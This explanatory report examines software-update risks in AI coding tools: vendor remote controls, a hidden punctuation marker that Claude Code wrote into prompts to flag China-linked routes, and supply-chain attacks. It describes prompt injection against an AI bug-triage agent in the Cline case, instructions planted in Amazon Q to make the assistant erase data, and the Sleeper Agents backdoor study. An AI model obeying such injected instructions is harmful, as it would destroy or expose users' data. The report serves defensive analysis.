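Anthropic can also stop old versions of Claude Code from working, because the program checks at every launch against a minimum version number that Anthropic sets remotely. This is a good way to retire a version with a dangerous flaw, but it also means that a firm that pins Claude Code to one version can keep using it only as long as Anthropic allows, unless the firm blocks the check. Antlers told The Register that preventing updates would take both pinning the version and blocking the update servers.

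The most worrying feature in the leak could search a server for skills, download and run them, and keep them active for the rest of the session. A switch limited it to Anthropic's employees. The Register called it a theoretical way to run code remotely if Anthropic turned it on for other people, because whoever controlled the server could supply any instructions.

The example is theoretical because customers could not use the feature, and the instructions would still have to work through the model and its tools. But it shows why a firm cannot treat the routes as separate. A program pinned to one version could receive a switch from one server and then download a skill from another without its version number changing.

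### Update defaults

Defaults matter because most people never change them. By default, only Codex among the five tools here lets the user decide whether to install a new version. The rows for Codex and Gemini CLI describe early 2026 and are less certain than the others.

| Tool | Installs new versions by default? | How to stop it | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes, the updater runs at every launch | Pin the version and block the update servers | March 2026, from the leaked source |
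| Codex | No, it checks at startup and offers the new version | Decline the offer, or turn off the check | Early 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Turn off automatic updates in the settings | Early 2026 |
| Qwen Code | Yes, it checks and installs at startup | Set general.enableAutoUpdate to false | May 2026 |
| Kimi Code | Yes | Turn off automatic updates | 2026 |

Alibaba's other command-line tool, Qoder, also updates itself by default. By contrast, the updater in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, is off until the user enables it, according to OpenClaw's *automatic updates*. Automatic installation is therefore a vendor's choice, since an agent can work without it.

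An administrator can use a system settings file to turn off Qwen Code's updates for everyone on a computer. According to Qwen Code's configuration guide, this file overrides user and project settings files. Environment variables and command-line options override the system file, so the administrator should check that none of them turns updates back on.

Updates can also change settings that users have already chosen. One release of Claude Code moved people who had chosen the model Fable 5.1 to a more general "fable" setting. Anthropic made the change at once on its Pro and Max plans, but waited for the organisation's permission on Team and Enterprise plans. Users could switch back with a command.

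The same release changed the rules for mods, a kind of add-on that Claude can write. In auto mode, mods that Claude writes are now turned on without a prompt, even under some sandbox restrictions that administrators can set. A mod's tool calls no longer cause a permission prompt, even if the user has written a rule that requires one. Rules that forbid an action still apply, as do the organisation's policies. A firm that relied on prompts would therefore need to read the release notes and change some of its "ask" rules to bans.

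Qwen Code's developers once merged two update settings, one that disabled automatic updates and one that only hid notices about them. They took the cautious option and turned automatic updates off for anyone who had used either setting. Someone who had wanted only to hide the notices might then have stopped receiving security fixes without realising it.

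## Whether users would notice a hidden change: the Claude Code marker

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic added a hidden check to Claude Code, and nobody outside the company described it publicly for about three months. The check looked for signs that a user was connected to China and recorded the result in the punctuation of an ordinary sentence. It seems to have done little harm, but it is a rare real-world test of whether users notice a vendor's hidden change, because Anthropic shipped it in normal updates to a tool that many skilled programmers use every day.

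### How the marker worked

Claude Code gives the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026), Thereallo, a web developer who writes under that name, published code from version 2.1.196 that could change the apostrophe and the marks between the numbers in this sentence. Thereallo calls this prompt steganography, after the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

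The check started from a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which holds the address where Claude Code sends model requests. If the user had left it empty or pointed it at Anthropic's own server, the program wrote the normal sentence and did nothing more. Most users never got past this point. For any other address, the program tested three things:

- **Whether the address was on a list of domains.** Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries. They included Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, along with many services that appear to relay or resell access to Claude. The first entry was simply "cn", so every address ending in .cn matched.
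- **Whether the address contained a keyword.** There were 11, including "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu", which are the names of Chinese AI developers.
- **Whether the computer's clock was set to Chinese time.** The program looked for the Shanghai and Urumqi time zones.

The first two results together determined which apostrophe appeared, and the third determined the date separator. The three digits in the table show the test results in order, with 1 for a match.

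| Server address | Apostrophe | Clock set elsewhere | Clock set to Chinese time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) | 2026-06-30 (000) | 2026/06/30 (001) |
| On the domain list only | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) | 2026-06-30 (100) | 2026/06/30 (101) |
| Contains a keyword only | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | 2026-06-30 (010) | 2026/06/30 (011) |
| Both | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | 2026-06-30 (110) | 2026/06/30 (111) |

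The marker combines one of four apostrophes with one of two separators, which gives eight possible states, or three bits of information. One of the eight is identical to the normal sentence. If a company in Berlin had used its own server at a neutral address, the check would have run but left the sentence unmarked.

Schmalbach ran the function with sample settings. A computer in Berlin that used proxyai.com got the right single quotation mark and hyphens (100). One in Shanghai that used deepseek.cn got the modifier letter prime and slashes (111). The four apostrophes look nearly the same in most programming fonts.

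Anthropic had also lightly scrambled the two lists by combining each byte with the number 91 and storing the result in a common text encoding. Anyone who found the function could undo this in minutes, but a simple search of the program for the listed domain names would have missed them.

### Who received the marker

The marker was part of the prompt, so it went to whichever server the user had chosen. Schmalbach points out that a company relaying requests could always see it, but Anthropic would see it only if that company forwarded the full prompt. He did not capture live traffic to find out how often companies do so.

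Anthropic probably chose this odd design to detect resellers. When a reseller passes a customer's request on to Claude, Anthropic sees the reseller's account and connection instead of the customer's. The reseller could easily strip out a separate data field, but it has to forward most of the prompt because the model can't answer the request without it. Anthropic could therefore use a mark in the prompt to identify requests that came through a known reseller on a supposedly normal account.

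The keyword test would help Anthropic only if a Chinese developer ran a relay that passed requests to Claude and kept the answers, which is one way to collect training data. When a request goes to DeepSeek's own model, the marker goes to DeepSeek, not Anthropic.

Suppose the engineering firm had pointed an affected version of Claude Code at its own copy of Kimi K3. The program would have changed the apostrophe if the server's name contained "moonshot", but not if it contained only "kimi", which is not a keyword. Either way, the sentence would have gone to the firm's server and stayed there.

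Hosting the model would therefore have kept this signal from Anthropic, although it does not stop all contact. Anthropic says in its documentation that the check for whether a faster mode is available goes directly to its own server, even when the user has set another address. The code that Thereallo published does not add the marker to that check.

### Dates, versions and exposure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
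|---|---|
| March | Anthropic launches the experiment, by its own account |
| 2 April | Version 2.1.91, the first with the marker |
| 29 June | Version 2.1.196, the last in which outsiders confirmed it |
| 30 June | Public discovery, and a reply from an Anthropic engineer |
| 1 July | Versions 2.1.197 and 2.1.198, probably without the marker |
| 2 July | Alibaba tells staff that it will ban Claude Code |
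| 8 July | China's vulnerability database issues an alert |
| 10 July | Alibaba's ban takes effect |

Published accounts disagree about several of these dates. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called the check "an experiment we launched in March", according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. But Schmalbach found a plain date sentence in version 2.1.90 and the check in 2.1.91, released on 2 April. Shihipar may have meant the month the team wrote or approved the check, and the gap between the two dates could be as short as two days. The source code that leaked on 31 March came from an earlier release, so people who studied the leak probably could not have found the marker.

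The Decoder credits the discovery of the marker to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, while Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, credits Thereallo. The Reddit user was probably first, because Schmalbach checked the code on 30 June in response to the Reddit post. ChinaTechNews.com's *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) also puts the Reddit post first, followed by a GitHub report that confirmed the marker in three late versions. Antiy dates the Reddit post to March, which cannot be right because the post described a version from the end of June.

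Shihipar replied on 30 June, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). He promised that the marker would be gone in "tomorrow's release". IT之家's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026) dates the removal to 2 July, probably because it was already 1 July in China when he posted.

Agentpedia names 2.1.197, released early on 1 July, as the version that removed the marker. The Chinese alert supports this, because the last version it covers is 2.1.196. But Anthropic's changelog for 2.1.197 doesn't mention the removal, and 2.1.198 was out by 06:17 UTC the same day, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026). If 2.1.198 removed the marker instead, the removal came only hours later. PC Gamer's *China's National Vulnerability Database warns* reports that 2.1.200 replaced 2.1.196 on 3 July, which overlooks the releases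 in between.

The marker lasted about 90 days, from 2 April to about 1 July. The affected range covers 106 version numbers, or more than one a day if Anthropic used them all. At that rate, a firm that wanted to inspect every update before installing it would have had to do so daily for three months. Everyone who ran one of those versions had the code, but it could mark only people who had set a custom address. Anthropic has not published how many people had done so.

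A firm that had pinned one of the affected versions would have kept the marker after 1 July, when users with automatic updates lost it.

### Anthropic's explanation and its critics

Shihipar said the check was meant to stop people reselling access to Claude without permission and to protect against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. On resale, Belanger cites a Washington Post finding that subscriptions costing $100 a month were on sale for as little as $12.

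Anthropic has accused organisations linked to Alibaba of doing this on a large scale. Quartz (2026) reports that the alleged activity involved roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks. That is about 27 exchanges per account per day, which a busy engineer could easily match. Anthropic might have struggled to identify such accounts by volume alone, so evidence of the route their requests had taken could have helped.

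Most of the people who examined the code accept that Anthropic had a real problem but object to how it tried to solve it. Thereallo wrote, "This is not a malicious feature", but thought that a tool with so much access to people's machines should be open about what it sends. Thereallo added that a serious adversary could defeat the check by changing the server's name or the computer's time zone, so it would mainly catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. LegitMichel777 was harsher, calling it "a fundamental violation of user trust". Schmalbach, who is building his own coding agent, called it "covert route fingerprinting" but said he would not call it proven spyware.

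The point about evasion is only partly convincing. A well-run laboratory could avoid the check once it knew about it. But for three months nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known, and small resellers may never have looked. An openly labelled field would have been easier to remove than a hidden marker.

Schmalbach's alternative, which is harder to dismiss, was for Anthropic to tell users that prompts might include routing information, without revealing where it appeared. This would have had little downside for Anthropic, and administrators could then have decided whether to accept the practice. According to Antiy, Anthropic's privacy policy mentioned collecting time zones and connection data, but its terms did not explain that Claude Code might write such information into prompts.

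### The Chinese alert and Alibaba's ban

The alert came from the National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the platform alleged that Claude Code could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without consent. It advised users to check their systems at once and either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a clean one.

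By then the marker had been gone for a week. The advice to upgrade is surprisingly mild compared with the American treatment of Kaspersky. The US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's updates because it distrusted whoever controlled them. The Chinese database flagged one piece of code, and one of the two remedies it listed was to install another update from Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That is a fair answer to Beijing but a poor one to everybody else, because the check ran on any machine with a custom address, and companies use that setting for ordinary reasons, such as controlling their spending or keeping their own records of requests. A European firm's employee working from Shanghai could have received a mark.

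Alibaba acted before the alert and went further. In an internal notice on 2 July, it classed Claude Code as high-risk software because of "back-door risks" and barred staff from using it in the office from 10 July. Shen (2026) reports this in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

Security may not have been the only motive. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation only weeks earlier, and Belanger cites an anonymous source who told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if caught breaking Anthropic's terms. Alibaba also told employees to use its own tool, Qoder, instead. Qoder also updates itself by default, so outside firms that made the same switch would be giving Alibaba the kind of access they had taken away from Anthropic.

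### Why people dispute the word "backdoor"

To a security engineer, a backdoor usually means a hidden way around a system's normal access controls, such as a secret password or a program that waits for outside commands. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, by the security company Penligent, checks the marker for the usual features of a backdoor and finds none. The published code did not let anyone run commands, collect files or steal passwords. Penligent prefers to call the marker a covert classification channel.

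The Chinese database used the word more loosely, for software that secretly sends information out. The label fits that definition, though the alert seems to overstate what was sent. The "location" only indicated whether the clock was set to one of two time zones. The alert's reference to identifiers is harder to assess. In the code that Thereallo published, Claude Code could put the user's email address into the same part of the prompt, but in plain text and separately from the marker.

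Antiy, which writes openly from a Chinese perspective, is more careful than the alert. It rates the evidence that some versions contained the hidden check as moderate to high, and the evidence of a transparency problem as strong. It considers it reasonable to infer that Anthropic used the marks to block users, give them a worse model or change its answers, but says nobody can verify this from outside. It finds insufficient evidence for "spyware" or the theft of code, and uses the term "backdoor risk" instead.

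That grading seems about right. The purpose Shihipar described implies that Anthropic's servers read the marks, since there was little other reason to send them. He did not explain what happened to an account whose requests carried one.

Antiy argues, less convincingly, that the marker shares the same underlying logic as *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write unsafe code when the prompt stated a particular year. A model could in principle learn to respond differently to an unusual apostrophe, but there is no evidence that Claude did.

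Outsiders could test this part by giving Claude the same coding tasks with the normal date sentence and with the fully marked one, then comparing how often the code had security flaws. With about 430 answers for each sentence, they would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, the increase CrowdStrike reported when prompts to DeepSeek mentioned Tibet. They would need a model from that spring, and they would still need Anthropic's own records to find out whether it had blocked accounts.

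### What the case shows about detection

An unusually large number of Claude Code users know how to reverse-engineer a program, yet finding the marker still took 89 days. According to KOCPC, a technology site that relayed a Cybernews report, LegitMichel777 started investigating because the Remote Control feature did not work behind a proxy. The user doesn't seem to have set out to find a hidden signal.

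Ordinary monitoring had little chance of catching the marker. It was part of a request that Claude Code was already sending, so it needed no new connection. In the usual text encoding, the altered apostrophes add one or two bytes each, and the slashes add none. The Chinese database urged organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely, but a monitor that tracks only destinations and volumes would have missed the marker. Turning off telemetry probably would not have stopped it, since the published code does not depend on that setting.

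Comparison would have worked much better. Two laptops using the same custom server, one set to Shanghai time and the other to Berlin time, would have sent visibly different dates. A company that ran its own server could also have searched its logs for date sentences with unusual characters, though it would have needed a reason to look. Someone who compared the code of versions 2.1.90 and 2.1.91 might have wondered why a function that wrote the date had started reading the server's address.

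Once people knew where to look, they confirmed the marker in about a day. Because npm keeps old versions, Schmalbach could download two neighbouring releases and find exactly where the marker first appeared. This would not have been possible with a single download that the vendor can replace, like Kimi Desktop's.

The 89 days is not a reliable estimate of the typical time. Anthropic did so little to hide the lists that a determined reader could recover them at once, and a spy would presumably hide a change more carefully. Other hidden changes may also have gone unnoticed, and nobody can know how many. But the attention that followed has probably made people more likely to examine the next release.

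The marker also went to everyone, which gave thousands of people the chance to find it. A malicious version sent only to the engineering firm would be on perhaps 20 laptops. The people who inspect Claude Code out of interest would have a clean copy and would truthfully report finding nothing wrong.

The case is a poor guide to how strongly the risk of discovery would deter a vendor. Anthropic removed the marker within about a day, and The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* reports that analysts expected Chinese developers to move to domestic tools more quickly. But Anthropic did not officially serve that market and had said it did not want those customers. A vendor caught copying the source code of paying customers would face a much worse reaction.

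### Published source code and the shipped program

Claude Code's source is not officially public, whereas Moonshot, Alibaba and OpenAI publish the source of their command-line tools. If one of them had openly added a similar check to its repository, a reader could have seen the list of domains as plain text. But users usually install a program that the vendor has already built, and they can learn what it does from the published source only if it was built from that source.

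A vendor that wanted to deceive its users could publish clean source code and add a few lines on its build machine before release. An outside attacker did something similar in 2024, hiding part of a backdoor in the release archives of xz, a widely used compression tool, and leaving that part out of the public repository.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 how deep the problem goes. He described it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award. His example used a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run:

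1. Thompson changes the compiler so that it recognises the source of the login program. When it translates that program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this change. He therefore adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it translates itself.
3. He builds this altered compiler once, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source.

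The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still inserts both changes into every new compiler it builds, and every login program it builds accepts the secret password. Even a user who reads all the source and compiles everything themselves gets the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

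Hardly anyone can follow that advice, and a vendor of coding tools would not need such an elaborate trick. The argument still matters because it shows there is a limit to what reading source code can prove, however many people read it.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a practical answer called diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

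### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds address the simpler deception, in which a vendor ships a program that doesn't match its published source. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Several people who don't trust one another can then build a release separately and compare its hash with the vendor's. If the hashes match, the vendor cannot have added anything after publishing the source, although a compiler they all share could still insert hidden code.

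Software doesn't normally behave this way. Build tools often record the time or a folder's name in the finished program, so two builds of the same source differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Developers have to remove these differences one by one. The Tor Browser, which people use to hide their location online, has had reproducible builds for more than a decade, and the Linux distribution Debian has made most of its packages reproducible.

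None of the main coding tools appears to promise this. Claude Code can't offer it to the public while its source is closed. The Mac copy that Thereallo inspected was validly signed with Anthropic's key, which confirmed that the marker came from Anthropic but didn't alert users to it. A firm can avoid having to check that the distributed program matches the published source by building Qwen Code or Kimi Code from that source, though it would have to deal separately with Kimi Code's two helper programs.

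A firm that installs from npm may get some help from provenance statements, which publishers can attach to a package. Each statement identifies the exact source code and the automated job that produced the package, and npm records it in a public log. A provenance statement is easier to provide than a reproducible build but proves less, since the firm has to trust the service that ran the job.

### Public release logs

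Even if the public release matches its source perfectly, the vendor could send the engineering firm a different program in a targeted update. Outsiders who rebuilt the public release would find nothing wrong with it.

A public release log makes this harder to hide. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a public list whose entries cannot be deleted. The updater on the user's machine installs only programs whose hashes are on the list. To send the firm a special version, the vendor would have to add that version's hash to the list, where people watching would see an entry that matches no known release.

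The updater can check this without downloading the whole log. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash stands for the entire list. Any change to an old entry would change that final hash. Proving that one release is on a list of about a million takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A dishonest vendor that also ran the log could still show the firm one list and the public another. The usual defence is to have independent organisations sign the log's latest state, and to make the updater require their signatures. Google uses public logs for the system software on its Pixel phones, and the Go programming language has one for the packages developers download.

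Codex probably comes closest to this among the coding tools. OpenAI appears to sign the Linux version with Cosign, which by default records each signature in a public log called Rekor. But it is not clear that Codex's updater requires the signature to be in that log.

A release log would not have exposed the marker, because Anthropic sent the same program to everyone. Public source code would have given readers a much better chance of finding it, and reproducible builds could have let them confirm that the program they received was built from that code. None of these measures would reveal what a vendor does on its own servers. They also wouldn't reveal a change made through remote settings, unless the vendor published and logged those settings too.

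### Testing detection with planted changes

The marker is a single case, and the vendor hid it carelessly. Vendors could get better evidence by planting harmless changes and measuring how long outsiders take to find them.

A vendor would announce that some releases over the next year would contain hidden but harmless signals, and offer a reward for each one found. Before each release, it would publish a hash of a document describing the signal, so that it could not lie about what it had planted. Some signals would go to every user, some to 1% of users, and some to a few companies that had agreed to take part. The vendor would deliver some signals as new code and others through remote settings. Ideally, one vendor with public source code and another with closed source code would run the same test.

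The reward would make people search harder than usual, so the results would overstate how often users notice hidden changes. If outsiders still missed most of the signals sent to a few companies, a buyer could not rely on other users to warn it. If they found those signals within days, a vendor or government planning a secret update would have to expect discovery, and the comparison with Kaspersky would be much weaker. If the results differed sharply between new code and remote settings, a firm that reviews only new versions would learn what it was missing.

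## Whether the vendor or an intruder is likelier to misuse updates

Since July 2025, intruders have repeatedly put unauthorised code into AI coding tools or into software those tools depend on. Over the same period, nobody has publicly shown that a model vendor used an update to steal a customer's files. This supports the view that intruders are likelier to misuse updates, but intrusions are also much easier to discover than misuse by a vendor.

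### M.E.Doc and SolarWinds

The 2017 attack through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes, shows what an intruder can do with a real vendor's updates. That spring, intruders slipped a backdoor into at least three of the program's updates. The backdoor could read the tax number of the company using the program, so the intruders could tell whose network they were in. On 27 June they used the backdoor to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but gave victims no practical way to recover their data. It spread from Ukrainian offices into the networks of multinational companies, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

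The SolarWinds intruders worked more quietly, altering Orion, a program for managing networks, while SolarWinds was compiling it. The company then signed their code and delivered it in normal updates from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, under 1% of the customers who had received the code. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, after its staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

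Russia had no legal power over either vendor, one Ukrainian and the other Texan, so avoiding Russian software would not have kept Russia out. Russia is not the only state to work this way. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon links a North Korean group to a surge in attacks on open-source packages.

### Stolen credentials

In July 2025 an outsider got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. According to the Amazon Web Services bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the build system had wider permissions than it should have. The outsider used it to add code to the assistant's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

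According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the code contained instructions meant to make the assistant erase data, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The affected version came out on 17 July, and Amazon had replaced it by 23 July. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions, but Amazon's bulletin gives no figure for the affected one. Outside researchers reported the change. AWS first said the change had not affected any end users, then acknowledged two days later that customers had received the malicious code.

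A month later somebody stole the publishing token for Nx, a tool for building large software projects with about 6 million installs a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* traces the theft to a flaw in an automated check on proposed code changes. Nx is not agent software, but the malware tried to use AI tools on the victims' machines, including Claude and Gemini. It searched for passwords and keys and posted what it found publicly on GitHub. CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports over 1,400 repositories of stolen data.

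Nx says the bad packages were available for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, puts it at just over five hours and thinks the packages may have reached thousands of developers. Members of the public alerted Nx. Its staff could tell the packages were fake because they lacked the provenance statements attached to real releases, but this had not stopped anyone from installing them.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had more warning. Security researcher Adnan Khan told the project on 1 January 2026 that its automated system for sorting bug reports was unsafe. The system let Claude run commands, so an outsider could trick Claude with a bug report and eventually reach the project's publishing credentials. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the project did nothing until Khan disclosed the problem publicly 39 days later. It then tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the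 wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed the AI agent OpenClaw.

That version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline does not explain how it noticed the problem, but it stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that the rest of the package was unchanged. Still, the attacker installed a program with wide privileges on other people's machines without their permission, and could have chosen a more harmful one.

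A case with a much larger reach involved LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. In March 2026 intruders stole its publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build system without a pinned version. *Incident Report* (2026), from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, describes malware that collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say the two bad versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. lilMONSTER, a security firm summarising PyPI's figures, says the registry took two hours and 32 minutes to block them. It also reports more than 119,000 downloads, a figure that apparently includes a second package, Telnyx, which the same attackers altered.

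The malware in LiteLLM was discovered because a mistake by the attackers made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. "We got lucky," Trend Micro said. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, it was discovered after an MCP plugin running in the code editor Cursor pulled in LiteLLM, which shows how a package can reach engineers who never chose it.

### The tampered copy of Claude Code

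On 29 October 2026 an intruder reached users of Claude Code without breaking into Anthropic, by replacing the copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the catalogue that Cursor runs for its editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a supplier that had exposed an access key Cursor had given it. The intruder used the key to open a store of recorded coding sessions, some of which contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. With those credentials the intruder got into internal tools and eventually the catalogue.

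Cursor had permission to keep those sessions for training models. Data that a vendor collects with permission can therefore help an intruder later, even if the vendor never misuses it.

The tampered extension was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It sent details of each user's machine to the intruder and tried to set up lasting remote access. The remote login failed on most machines because of errors in the code and missing administrator rights, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Neither account explains how Cursor spotted the extension.

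Early reports were wrong about which channel distributed the malware. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) said the next day that someone had compromised the official extension on Open VSX, the public catalogue that Cursor copies from, and raised the possibility that an Anthropic employee's account was involved. Cursor later found that Open VSX had never held the malware, and Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that Anthropic's systems were not compromised.

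All five intruders relied on stored credentials that an automated system or a supplier had exposed. Nx, Cline and LiteLLM have since moved to publishing methods that tie a release to a particular automated job, leaving no permanent token to steal. This should help, but *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in npm's version.

### Publishers who turn on their users

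In the postmark-mcp case of September 2025, the package's own developer misused an update, without any break-in. Postmark is a service for sending email, and a developer unconnected with it published a tool server under its name on npm. After 15 clean versions, he released one with an extra line that sent him a hidden copy of every email. Koi, a security company, found the change with an automated scanner. When Koi contacted him, he did not answer but deleted the package, which did not protect people who had already installed it. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own tool server on npm.

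Koi's estimate of the damage is unreliable. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth led to active use, and concluded that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total and dates the upload to 15 September, which means the exposure lasted days rather than the months Koi suggests. Koi also has a commercial interest in a high estimate, because it sells a product that blocks such packages.

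Attackers have since used the same approach with skills. Researchers at Zenity Labs found people copying useful skills and later adding code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

These cases support part of the argument about vendors. In each one, the person who legitimately controlled the updates misused them, and passwords and signatures did not prevent this. But an unknown developer with one small package has far less to lose than Moonshot or Anthropic.

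### What vendors have done

The nearest thing to vendor misuse in a major coding tool is the Claude Code marker, which was used to sort users but wasn't used to steal anything. The Kaspersky case doesn't prove vendor misuse either, because the US government never published evidence that the company had used its updates to spy.

An older case outside AI is more troubling. In 2009 Etisalat, a telecoms company in the United Arab Emirates, told its BlackBerry customers to install what it called a performance update. Customers noticed that it drained their batteries, and the phones' maker said it was surveillance software. Etisalat insisted it was meant to improve the network.

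In 2020 the American security company Trustwave found a hidden program it named GoldenSpy on the network of a client doing business in China. The program had arrived with tax software that the client's Chinese bank required, and it let an outsider run commands on the client's machine. Within days of Trustwave's report, the tax software's updater delivered another program that deleted GoldenSpy and its traces. Trustwave could not establish whether the tax software's maker was responsible.

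The longest deception, at the Swiss company Crypto AG, did not need updates because the cipher machines it sold to more than 100 governments were already weakened. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company from 1970. Suspicions surfaced over the years, but the full story did not come out until 2020.

### What the count can show

Judging by these cases, an outsider is much more likely than a major vendor to put malicious code in a coding tool's update. For the engineering firm, the most likely attacker is a password thief with little interest in whose laptop it is.

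The firm should be more careful about concluding that vendors don't misuse updates, because such misuse could be hard to detect. Intruders who attack every customer at once crash machines and leave stolen data in public, while a vendor acting on a secret order would probably target a few customers and not tell them.

Suppose that outsiders discover one in twenty of the updates that a government secretly orders, each independently of the others. If there had been 14 such updates, the chance that nobody had found any would be about one in two (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). If outsiders discover half of them, the chance of missing all of just five updates would be about 3%. Both discovery rates are invented. Nobody knows the real one, but a test with planted changes would help to estimate it.

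The count of known cases also misses careful intruders. SolarWinds' customers ran the altered program for more than eight months, and LiteLLM's attackers might have gone undetected for longer if their code had been better. The known cases are therefore skewed towards careless criminals, and a defence ministry can learn less from them than an ordinary firm can. A spy who wants the ministry's files might be an intruder or work through the vendor, and would try to avoid detection either way.

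### Defences against three adversaries

A firm can't be sure who will attack, so it helps to compare defences by which attackers they stop. In the table, an intruder "with the keys" has either stolen the vendor's signing key or made the vendor's build system sign malicious code.

| Defence | Intruder without the keys | Intruder with the keys | The vendor itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, if the updater rejects unsigned files | Stops a replaced file | No help | No help |
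| Checksums from an independent record | Catch a replaced file | Catch changes to an old release, but not a bad new one | Can expose a special version sent to one customer |
| Waiting a week before installing | Avoids attacks that others find in time | Avoids the careless ones | Helps only if the change goes to others and someone reports it |
| Pinning, if the tool checks the files | Blocks new versions | Blocks new versions | Blocks new versions, but not remote settings |
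| Independent builds from public source | Avoid a replaced download | Avoid code added during the build, but not code added to the source | Force the vendor to put the change in the public source |
| Network limits that the firm controls | Block unapproved destinations | Block unapproved destinations | Block unapproved destinations, but not a vendor that hosts the model |

Signing updates stops only an intruder without the keys, because the updater can check only which key signed a file. The SolarWinds intruders' code passed because the company had signed it, and a malicious update from the vendor would pass too. Kimi Desktop's updater reportedly did not enforce signatures, so it would not have stopped even an intruder without the keys.

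The Nx, Cline and LiteLLM intruders stole publishing tokens, which let them upload packages under the real package names. A separate signature could have stopped them if users' machines had required it and the maintainers had kept the signing key away from the tokens. LiteLLM stored the publishing credentials for several services in one shared environment, so a signing key kept there would probably have leaked too.

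Waiting a week to install updates would have protected a firm from the Nx, Cline, LiteLLM and Cursor attacks, which all ended within half a day. A week would only just have been long enough to avoid Amazon's bad release, and it would not have protected against SolarWinds. Waiting also depends on other people installing first and noticing trouble, although scanners like Koi's can examine a release before anyone is harmed. LiteLLM's own developers now plan to wait before taking new versions of the packages they use.

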